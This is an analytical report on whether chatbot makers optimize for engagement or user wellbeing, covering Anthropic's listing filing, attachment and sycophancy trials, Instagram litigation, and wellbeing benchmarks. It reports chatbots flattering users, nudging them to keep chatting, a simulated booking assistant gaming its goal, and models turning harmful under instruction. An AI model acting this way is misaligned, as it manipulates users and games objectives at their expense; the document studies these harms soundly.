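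The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it, which is more reassuring than the worst cases in the disempowerment study. The Oxford group's early results are more in line with the concern about approval, since users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. As in the earlier study, this is only a correlation, and Claude itself sorted the conversations into categories. The outside researchers saw only the totals. As Anthropic describes them, none of the three projects examined reward signals, A/B tests or the company's product goals.

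### The measures in the stock market filing

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures Sacra relays from the filing cover customers and finances, but not Claude's active users, the retention rate for individual users or time spent using Claude.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
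| Share of nine-month revenue billed by usage | 79% |
| Share of nine-month revenue from subscriptions | 21% |
| Customers worth at least $100,000 over 12 months | more than 11,900 |
| Their share of 12-month revenue | 74% |
| Smaller customers | about 40 million |
| Net revenue retention | about 900% |

The last measure is the nearest to engagement. By its usual definition:

net revenue retention = revenue this year from last year's customers ÷ revenue from the same customers last year

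At 900%, existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Because most of them pay by usage, the figure largely reflects how much more they use Claude. The figure would be the same if half had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much. Anthropic is presenting growing use per customer to investors as good news, much as OpenAI did with total time spent. The growth is probably more benign in Anthropic's case, because a company that pays for software can check whether it works.

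The filing also includes a measure that favours efficiency. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A model that pads its answers does worse on this measure, although a company can also improve it by cutting prices.

### Principles or business customers

The filing suggests that Anthropic could afford its pledge. The average large customer brought in about $2.2 million over 12 months, and the average smaller one about $230. Claude also has a small public audience. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. OpenAI's ads pilot had reached an annual rate of about $100 million by March. The same rate for an audience of Claude's size would be about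 $15 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. A mature advertising business would earn far more, but in February 2026 Anthropic was giving up very little revenue and gaining a selling point.

However, having business customers explains less of Anthropic's rejection of engagement as a goal than this comparison implies. PitchBook (2026) contrasts Anthropic with consumer AI companies, whose retention is "behavioral rather than contractual". But at the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company had earned in the previous three months, so it too depends on customers choosing to keep using Claude.

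Business customers also give Anthropic little reason to protect a lonely person who talks to Claude every night. Their revenue explains why the company can do without ads, but not why it wrote rules about emotional reliance or published a study that reflects badly on its own chatbot. Those decisions are modest evidence of principle, because they risk little revenue compared with releasing a less flattering model that the company expects will drive subscribers away.

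Anthropic also has some legal freedom to put users ahead of profit. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. This lets directors turn down advertising revenue but doesn't require them to.

The position will be harder to hold if revenue from business customers weakens. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic would be especially exposed if companies rebelled against the cost of AI. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that the company's growth slowed that quarter and it returned to an operating loss. Weaker business revenue would make revenue from ordinary users more important, and Anthropic has reserved the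 right to reconsider advertising.

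## Measuring healthy use: the MIT and OpenAI trial and later proposals

Anthropic tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement, and OpenAI says it wants engagement to be healthy. To act on these aims, either company would need a metric that separates use that benefits people from use that doesn't. Several randomized trials since 2025 offer evidence on whether such a metric is possible. One found that people can grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less and gaining nothing measurable from it, so neither usage nor approval is a sufficient measure by itself.

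### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology, and some talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

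Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, socializing with family and friends, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it), and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life). The table gives the main regression coefficients. Dashes mark comparisons where the researchers did not highlight a difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Dependence | Problematic use |
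|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice vs text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal vs free topics | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic are small. The largest coefficient, 0.11 for dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations if it is in points on the five-point scale. Surprisingly, the voice that OpenAI had made more engaging was associated with less dependence than plain text.

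But these figures compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the groups did not. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use does harm, the engaging voice did part of its harm by prolonging use, and the adjusted figure leaves that part out:

total effect of the voice = effect at equal minutes + effect of the extra minutes

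A company deciding whether to launch the voice needs to know its total effect. The voices' advantages were also smaller among people who used them longer, and long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than long use of text.

Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socializing slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so any attachment people formed in the first few days was included in their starting level. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who signed up finished, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025).

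### Heavy use and loneliness

The last row of the table shows only a correlation, because participants chose how much longer than five minutes to chat. Those who spent more time ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. Long chats may have reduced the time they spent with friends. But a breakup in the second week could also have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people.

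Phang and colleagues found hints that the link between socializing and ChatGPT use runs both ways. People who socialized less at the start went on to spend slightly more time using ChatGPT (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more lost more social contact (−0.22). The stronger correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more.

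Even the heavy users in the trial spent fairly little time with the chatbot. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.7, so the results can't show the effects of using it for three hours a day.

Phang and colleagues studied heavier use in OpenAI's logs by comparing randomly chosen voice users with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. They used 25 classifiers to sort more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name.

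Most of the about 6,000 heavy users studied, who mostly spoke English, rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Among the heavy users tracked over time, the rates fell or stayed level for most and rose for a small group. In 4,076 survey replies, heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. However, the survey popped up on the website, and Advanced Voice Mode had at first worked only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people the study was about.

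A company would notice that a new model was bad for this top tenth only if it measured them separately, as with the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

### Wanting, liking and benefiting

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people sometimes keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this happens with chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm and confiding, by adding or subtracting this direction in measured amounts.

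They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| | Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| | How likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Wanting | Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| | Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
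| Benefit | How helpful (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference |
| | Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| | Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference |

The warm versions led by 11 points on engagingness in the first session but by 4 in the twentieth. A company that compared the versions after one session would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting lead almost threefold. Participants' sadness at parting rose over the same period, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

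Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's own trend and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which they call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or a rise from roughly 20% to 24%. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, they estimate one additional case for every 11 people. These were not clinical diagnoses, and "dependency" is a strong word for feeling sadder when a chat ends.

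Still, the pattern weakens the argument that people return to a chatbot because it helps them. Daily return may measure how much people want to use the chatbot, which rose in this trial without any gain in health. The trial can't confirm this, because participants had agreed to talk every weekday, whether or not they would have come back on their own.

A moderate warmth setting, 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest, was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment. A company that raised warmth in small steps and kept whatever users found engaging would end up near that setting, even if it never aimed to create attachment. The researchers put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28.

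*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) complicates the view that chatbots are addictive. In its 21-day experiment, 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Few people consider a daily word game harmful, so a habit should count against a product only if there is further evidence of harm. A comforting design doesn't guarantee a benefit either. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports a two-week trial with nearly 300 first-year students, in which texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, but talking to a supportive chatbot did no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

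### Effects away from the chatbot

A chatbot can also change how people feel about other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. The chatbot affirmed the first group's views, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the views of the third. A fourth group used none of these chatbots.

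People with the flattering version felt better after their conversations and rated them as more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with others as before, so flattery seems to have changed how they felt about that time. A company looking at ratings alone would have picked the flattering version despite its worse effect on social satisfaction. However, the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, which made flattery unusually risky.

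Even practical use of chatbots may increase loneliness and reduce social contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. General wellbeing and mood did not change detectably.

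The evidence is moderate. The effect is small, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the researchers' adjustments for this gave similar results. If the effect is real, it is a problem for using task success as a measure, because ChatGPT may have answered the recipe question perfectly and also removed a reason for the user to phone their mother.

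### OpenAI's attachment rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, one kind of unhealthy use. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The post also estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

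To get these figures, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what counts as a concerning conversation. For attachment, the main sign is an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then estimated how often such conversations occur in real use. It warns that the figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

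False alarms matter a great deal when attachment is this rare. Suppose that 0.10% of users are truly attached, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but did not publish its detector's error rates. The detector also can't find people who are deeply attached but never write anything that reveals it.

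OpenAI's other published scores measure the quality of the chatbot's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 50% with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97% with the October version. Clinicians who judged replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A reply that encourages someone to see friends is probably better than one that doesn't, but the score doesn't measure whether the person does so.

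Both kinds of figure can serve as guardrails. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, and lists it alongside categories such as hate and self-harm in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. OpenAI could also track the rate among users in A/B tests. It is large enough to run a test with about 290,000 users in each group, which would usually detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%.

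A company needs to measure a chatbot's benefits as well as its harm rate, because a low harm rate doesn't make a chatbot successful. A chatbot that sent only blank replies would have no attached users. The rate can also fall just because the user base grows. If ChatGPT gained 400 million users who only wanted help with homework, the same 1.2 million attached people would make up 0.10% of users instead of 0.15%. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT safety summaries to help it recognize risks that build up over time. The company also checked whether users preferred the replies with or without the summaries in everyday chats, and found no meaningful preference.

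### Four candidate measures

Measuring Musk's "unregretted" minutes would have required asking random users the next day whether they regretted their time, and such a survey is not hard to run. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people, measured regret about what people had told a chatbot, among other outcomes. Detecting a rise in regret from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 answers for each version of a chatbot, or 300,000 requests per version if 5% of people reply. The main drawback is that the requests annoy people. The survey also misses any harm that people don't trace to the chatbot. For example, someone who has become less satisfied with their friends after three weeks of flattery won't regret the flattery if they don't see the connection. The survey is also easy to game, because a chatbot could end every long session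 by telling users how much they had achieved.

**Ratings after the outcome is known.** *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimized for wellbeing, proposes asking users who opt in to rate a conversation days or weeks later. Companies would first use the ratings to evaluate models, and later to train them if the ratings prove valid. Follow-ups would catch bad advice like the advice the tenant received, but slowly and only when people reply. They also can't measure the success of an evening's chat that had no goal, or show whether a landlord would have fixed a boiler anyway. A model trained on whether people reach their goals could learn to talk them into easier ones, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

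**Wellbeing in long-running comparison groups.** A company could randomly keep some consenting users on a less warm version for a year and survey both groups on their wellbeing. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people per group at the end. Many would leave before then. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, only 37% returned after about a year. At that rate, the company would have to start with 17,000 people per group, and paying each an assumed $20 would cost $680,000. That is cheap for OpenAI, and this is the only one of the four methods that could detect harms users don't notice.

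It is unlikely to detect rare ones, however. If a new model lowered the wellbeing of 0.15% of users by a full standard deviation without affecting anyone else, the average would fall by 0.0015 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 7 million people per group. A company could also make its new model look better by comparing it with an unusually bad old one, or by using a dozen questionnaires and publishing only the best result. Registering the plan in advance, as researchers did for most of the trials above, makes such selective publishing harder.

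**Caps on extreme use.** Companies already log minutes, so they could easily limit very long use or track the share of people above three hours a day. Break reminders are a milder option. The evidence doesn't show where the limit should be. In Zhao and colleagues' study of a two-week break, heavy users did not gain detectably more than others, as they should have if minutes themselves made people lonely. That result is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the main effect. A cap also applies equally to a programmer with a deadline and someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot, and it misses harm done in ten minutes. The company can meet it by ending sessions just short of the limit and drawing people back the next morning, and users can get round it by opening a competitor's app.

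Because these measures have different weaknesses, a company would do better to combine them than to choose one. It could aim to improve task success, use the attachment rate as a guardrail, and run a long comparison every year or so to check whether improvements in either measure are associated with better lives for users.

### Whether a company should decide

Many adults would object that their wellbeing is none of OpenAI's business. Someone who enjoys talking to a warm chatbot every evening has not asked the company to assess their friendships. Questionnaires also contain judgments about how to live. A scale that counts less contact with friends as worse gives a low score to a contented recluse, and to someone who is at home all day caring for a parent and is glad of the company. People also differ in how they respond. In the Oxford trial, liking and wanting rose together in 45% of participants,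 about twice as many as showed the worrying pattern.

This is a good argument against secretly steering people towards a company's idea of the good life, but a weaker one against measuring wellbeing. OpenAI has to give ChatGPT some default manner. If it doesn't consider wellbeing, it will choose that manner by users' approval or return visits, which also favour some ways of living over others. OpenAI could publish what it learns and let adults choose the tone and set their own time limits.

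Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that giving users a choice is enough. They had 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best rather than because its advice was more useful. But these people had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each version, and nobody had told them about the effect on satisfaction with friends. Researchers could run an experiment in which they tell half the participants about this effect before they choose. If most of the informed participants still preferred flattery, a company would have much less reason to overrule them.

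## What evidence could show which measure decides

A company can survey its users' wellbeing, publish the results and still choose its next model by how many users come back each day. To learn which measure determines the company's choices, outsiders need to know what it did when its measures conflicted. Social media offers the best precedent, because in 2026 two California courts compared Meta's internal goals for Instagram with what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in public.

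### Instagram's goals in court

In 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time spent, according to Arab News' *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximize screentime* (2026). In February 2026 he testified in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman was suing Meta and YouTube over what she called a childhood addiction to social media. Island Times' *Mark Zuckerberg tells court Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screen* reports that her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit increases in time spent. Other documents contained goals to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which requires users to be at least 13, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

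Zuckerberg answered that Meta once had such goals but that he had dropped them in favour of "utility and value". The dates partly support him, since most of the internal documents that focused on time spent came from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But Lanier also showed the jury later "milestones", which projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). A milestone can be only a forecast, but it becomes a goal if managers judge a team by whether it reaches it.

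Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for value, arguing that people do more of what is useful to them. Turley defends ChatGPT's retention metric in almost the same way. Lanier asked whether doing more of something could also be a sign of addiction. Zuckerberg conceded that it could, but didn't think this applied to Instagram. The jury found both companies liable in March, and the woman was to receive $6 million in total.

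A second trial, which four states brought against Meta, opened in Oakland on 18 August. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes one exhibit, a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". The email is clear evidence of a growth goal, but it is a decade old and doesn't show how the goal affected any particular feature.

George Volichenko was a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023. His team wanted Meta to turn on "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling, by default for younger teenagers, but Meta refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). This refusal is more informative than a goal because it shows what managers chose when usage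 and a wellbeing feature conflicted. However, the reason for it comes from one former employee, who left soon afterward because he felt that Meta didn't share his values.

The default mattered because hardly anyone turned the feature on. At one point 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document reported by Michigan Public (2026), so turning it on by default could have reached up to 55 times as many. Meta made it the default on teen accounts in late 2024, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told the court that this made the early figure "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Meta had acted only after the states sued in 2023. If the lawsuit was the reason, Meta may have valued teenagers' breaks no more than before and changed the default only because refusing had become riskier.

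On 26 August, eight days into the trial, Meta settled with a coalition of more than 50 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the main terms. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm.

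The settlement could help show which measure decides mainly through the records it will create. It doesn't forbid Meta to set goals for time spent or require it to publish its metrics. Meta must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and give an independent auditor data on how well the interruptions work. It has to report these data separately for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and at least 90, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If Meta decides against redesigning the interruptions, it has to document why or lose the legal presumption that it is complying. The auditing lasts five years, according to the privacy group EPIC. By comparison, the figures OpenAI voluntarily released in October gave a single rate for all teenagers' conversations in which a break reminder appeared, according to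 Geo News.

These terms don't extend to the chatbot industry. The limit on each app drops to one hour if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules. The agreement lets new competitors join that list but excludes products that are primarily AI chatbots. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If so, some will presumably move to a chatbot.

### Usage figures and conflicting measures

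Zuckerberg's concession to Lanier explains why outsiders can't tell from usage data which measure a company uses to choose its models. People return to a chatbot that does their accounts well, and they also return to one they use compulsively. Both would increase the number of daily users, so a company could grow in the same way whether it chose models for their usefulness or for how often people return.

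A calculation with invented probabilities shows how little an ordinary launch reveals. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company chooses its models by daily return or by task success. If a candidate model raises return, a company that goes by return ships it 95% of the time. A company that goes by task success ships it 80% of the time, because most models that bring people back are also more useful. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

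P(return decides, given the launch) = P(launch if return decides) ÷ [P(launch if return decides) + P(launch if task success decides)]

The launch raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 54%. It would be stronger evidence if the outsider also learned that the candidate lowered task success. A company that decides by return might still ship such a candidate 90% of the time, and a company that decides only by task success might ship it 10% of the time. The launch would then raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. It would take about 13 ordinary launches to raise it as much.

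Cases in which the measures conflict are the informative ones, and few of them are public. HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, did well on both approval and daily return, so its launch can't show which of the two mattered more. GPT-5, a less affirming model, might be a counterexample to the view that OpenAI bases its decisions on usage, but only if the company expected to lose users by releasing it.

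### What a series of decisions reveals

A company insider with access to past releases could work out how much each measure counts, even if no manager ever wrote it down. The following table compares six hypothetical candidate models with the model in use at the time. Approval and task success are changes in percentage points, and harm is additional harmful conversations per 100,000.

| Candidate | Daily users | Approval | Task success | Harm | Decision |
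|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +3 | +1 | 0 | Shipped |
| 2 | +1% | 0 | −2 | 0 | Shipped |
| 3 | −1% | 0 | +4 | 0 | Shipped |
| 4 | −1% | +4 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |
| 5 | +1% | 0 | 0 | +5 | Rejected |
| 6 | +3% | 0 | 0 | +5 | Shipped |

Assume that the company ships a candidate whenever this score is above zero:

score = change in daily users + a × approval + t × task success − h × harm

The company's **implicit weights**, a, t and h, are the percentages of daily users it would give up for one more point of approval, one more point of task success, and one fewer harmful conversation per 100,000, respectively.

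Candidate 2 shipped, so 1 − 2t is above zero and t is below 0.5. Candidate 3 shipped although it lost users, so 4t is above 1 and t is above 0.25. The company therefore values a point of task success as much as between 0.25% and 0.5% of daily users. It turned down candidate 4, so a is below 0.25, which means the company values a point of approval less than a point of task success. By the same method, candidates 5 and 6 put h between 0.2 and 0.6.

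Candidates 5 and 6 also show how the company treats harm. Both add five harmful conversations per 100,000, so if harm were a guardrail with a fixed limit, the company would have to treat them alike. Instead, it rejected the one that gained 1% more users and shipped the one that gained 3%, so it accepts this added harm when the gain in users is large enough.

A single launch provides much less information. If candidate 2 were the only known case, t could be anywhere from zero to just under 0.5, so the company might value task success or ignore it completely. If candidate 2 had also raised approval by three points, the upper limit would be uncertain too, because it would depend on how much the company valued approval. A company that valued approval highly (a = 1) could have shipped candidate 2 with any t below 2.

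Outsiders usually see only what a company ships. From the four launches in the table, they could infer that h is below 0.6 but not set a minimum for it, so they couldn't rule out that the company ignores harm. They would also learn nothing about the value of approval. The minimum for h and the limit on the value of approval both come from the rejected candidates.

Real candidates change every measure at once, so an analyst would have to solve many inequalities together. The analyst would also need the estimates managers had at the time, because managers acted on those estimates even if they turned out to be wrong. Factors outside the table matter too, such as what a model costs to run or whether a competitor has just released a better one. The weights can also change, as Meta's may have after the states sued.

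The blogger varunprajan makes a similar argument about OpenAI in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so most differences between two versions are probably both statistically and practically significant. Which version ships then depends on how people weigh the main metrics against the guardrails. The post treats the withdrawal of HH as evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put engagement first. That is correct, but OpenAI withdrew HH after a public outcry, so concern for its reputation or for users could explain the decision.

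### Internal evidence, ranked

Some company records would be much better evidence than others of which measure decides. The table ranks five kinds by how strong that evidence would be and matches each with the places where a measure can have an effect: training, the choice between versions, guardrails, growth goals and figures for investors.

| Rank | Evidence | Place it reveals | Main weakness |
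|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes kept although they cost usage, or withdrawn although they raised it | Choice between versions, guardrails | Such cases are rare, and fear of bad publicity or lawsuits may explain them |
| 2 | Reward signals and their weights | Training | A large weight can have little effect |
| 3 | A/B test scorecards, including those of rejected versions | Choice between versions, guardrails | A scorecard may list dozens of measures that nobody acted on |
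| 4 | Launch decisions without scorecards | Choice between versions | Most fit several explanations |
| 5 | Team goals and bonuses | Growth goals, sometimes figures for investors | Staff can meet a goal without changing the model |

The strongest evidence is a change that a company makes even though it reduces usage. Meta's refusal to turn on Take a Break is evidence of the opposite priority, since Meta gave up a safety feature to protect usage. A loss of users shows that a company put something else ahead of usage only if managers expected or knew about the loss when they made the decision, or left the change in place after they found out.

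Reward signals rank above scorecards because training makes vastly more choices than a release committee. But anyone who obtains the weights also needs to know how much the scores vary:

influence of a reward ≈ its weight × the spread of its scores among drafts of the same answer

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and user approval a weight of 0.2. If drafts typically differ by 0.2 points in correctness and 0.9 in approval, multiplying each weight by the typical difference gives correctness an influence of 0.12 and approval 0.18. Approval would shape the model more despite having a third of the weight, so a lawyer who asked only for the weights would wrongly conclude that correctness mattered more.

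A list of rewards without any usage measure wouldn't clear a company either, because, as Paleka argues, the company could still favour retention when it decides which updates to keep. Scorecards would help settle this by showing, for example, whether the "usage patterns" in OpenAI's A/B tests include minutes. If minutes never appeared on a scorecard or in the discussion of a release, they probably didn't decide it directly. If they did appear, they still might not have mattered, so a scorecard is most useful together with a memo explaining the decision.

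Goals rank last as evidence because they are furthest from decisions about the model. OpenAI's growth memos show what its leaders wanted, but a team could have pursued more daily users without changing the model, for example by fixing the login page. Bonuses are better evidence than memos because a manager whose pay depends on daily users has a personal reason to ship candidate 2, whatever the company's official priorities.

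### Tests of chatbots' behaviour

Outsiders without access to such records can test the chatbots themselves. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for **dark patterns**, design tricks that influence people against their own intentions, often for profit. It uses 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and "user retention", and other language models grade the answers. The retention category covers attempts to seem like the user's friend, not how long conversations last. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate in that category, at 97%.

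Kran and colleagues conclude that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. A test of the models' answers cannot establish this, because the answers would look the same whether a developer rewarded favourable mentions or the model learned them from training examples in which an assistant introduces itself and its maker.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, covers more aspects of wellbeing. It contains 800 scenarios and eight principles, one of which is respect for the user's attention, according to Built In. The company tested 15 models on the scenarios, both under normal conditions and with an instruction to disregard human interests. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, although they nudged users to keep chatting. With the instruction, 10 of the 15 began to behave harmfully, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1,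 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained prosocial.

The result under instruction matters in practice because companies do give chatbots such instructions, as xAI did with its jealous companion Ani. A model that ignores them gives users some protection from the company that deploys it. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) presents HumaneBench as a response to the lack of standards for telling whether chatbots safeguard wellbeing or just maximize engagement. The test can show whether a chatbot's replies respect a tired user's time, but not what the developer maximized, because the chatbot may give the same replies whether the company was careless or deliberately sought engagement.

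MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a later, larger test built by researchers at MIT. It uses conversations of several turns, which give a chatbot more opportunity to keep someone talking than a single reply does. The lab reports results for ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. The test has more than 800 measures of behaviour, so it could detect habits that earlier tests missed, but it could also produce false alarms. If researchers compared two identical models on 800 measures, using the customary 5% significance threshold for each, they would expect about 40 statistically significant differences by chance.

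All three tests can show that something is wrong with a company's model, and anyone can repeat them after each update. A company could also use them as guardrails. But looking at one habit in detail helps explain why a chatbot behaves as it does.

### ChatGPT's teaser endings

In early 2026, many users complained that ChatGPT ended its answers with teasers. OpenAI's release notes for an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, promised fewer offers that begin with "if you want" and fewer lines that hint at a surprise, such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. Critics on Reddit saw the phrases as a way to drive engagement. Their suspicion is natural because websites have long used similar lines to get clicks.

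An answer that ends with "If you want, I can turn this into a shopping list" offers additional work that the user may well need, while one that ends with "I can tell you three things that most people get wrong" holds back information that could have been included. Both endings can bring another message, and a count of messages doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose 40% of 1,000 answers end in one of these two ways, and users reply "yes" to a quarter of those. Messages rise by 100, or 10%, whether the users receive a shopping list or the rest of an answer they had already asked for.

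The habit could have arisen without any plan to prolong conversations. Annotators who judged one answer at a time may have preferred those that offered a next step because the offers seemed helpful. The model may have picked up the style from earlier messages, as Meta's chat characters did with emojis. In its launch post of 3 March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI said the model had fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and that the release reflected user feedback. A model that has learned to avoid dead ends might well finish every answer with an invitation, though OpenAI didn't give this as the cause. It is also possible that someone at OpenAI saw that versions with teasers brought more messages and kept them for that reason.

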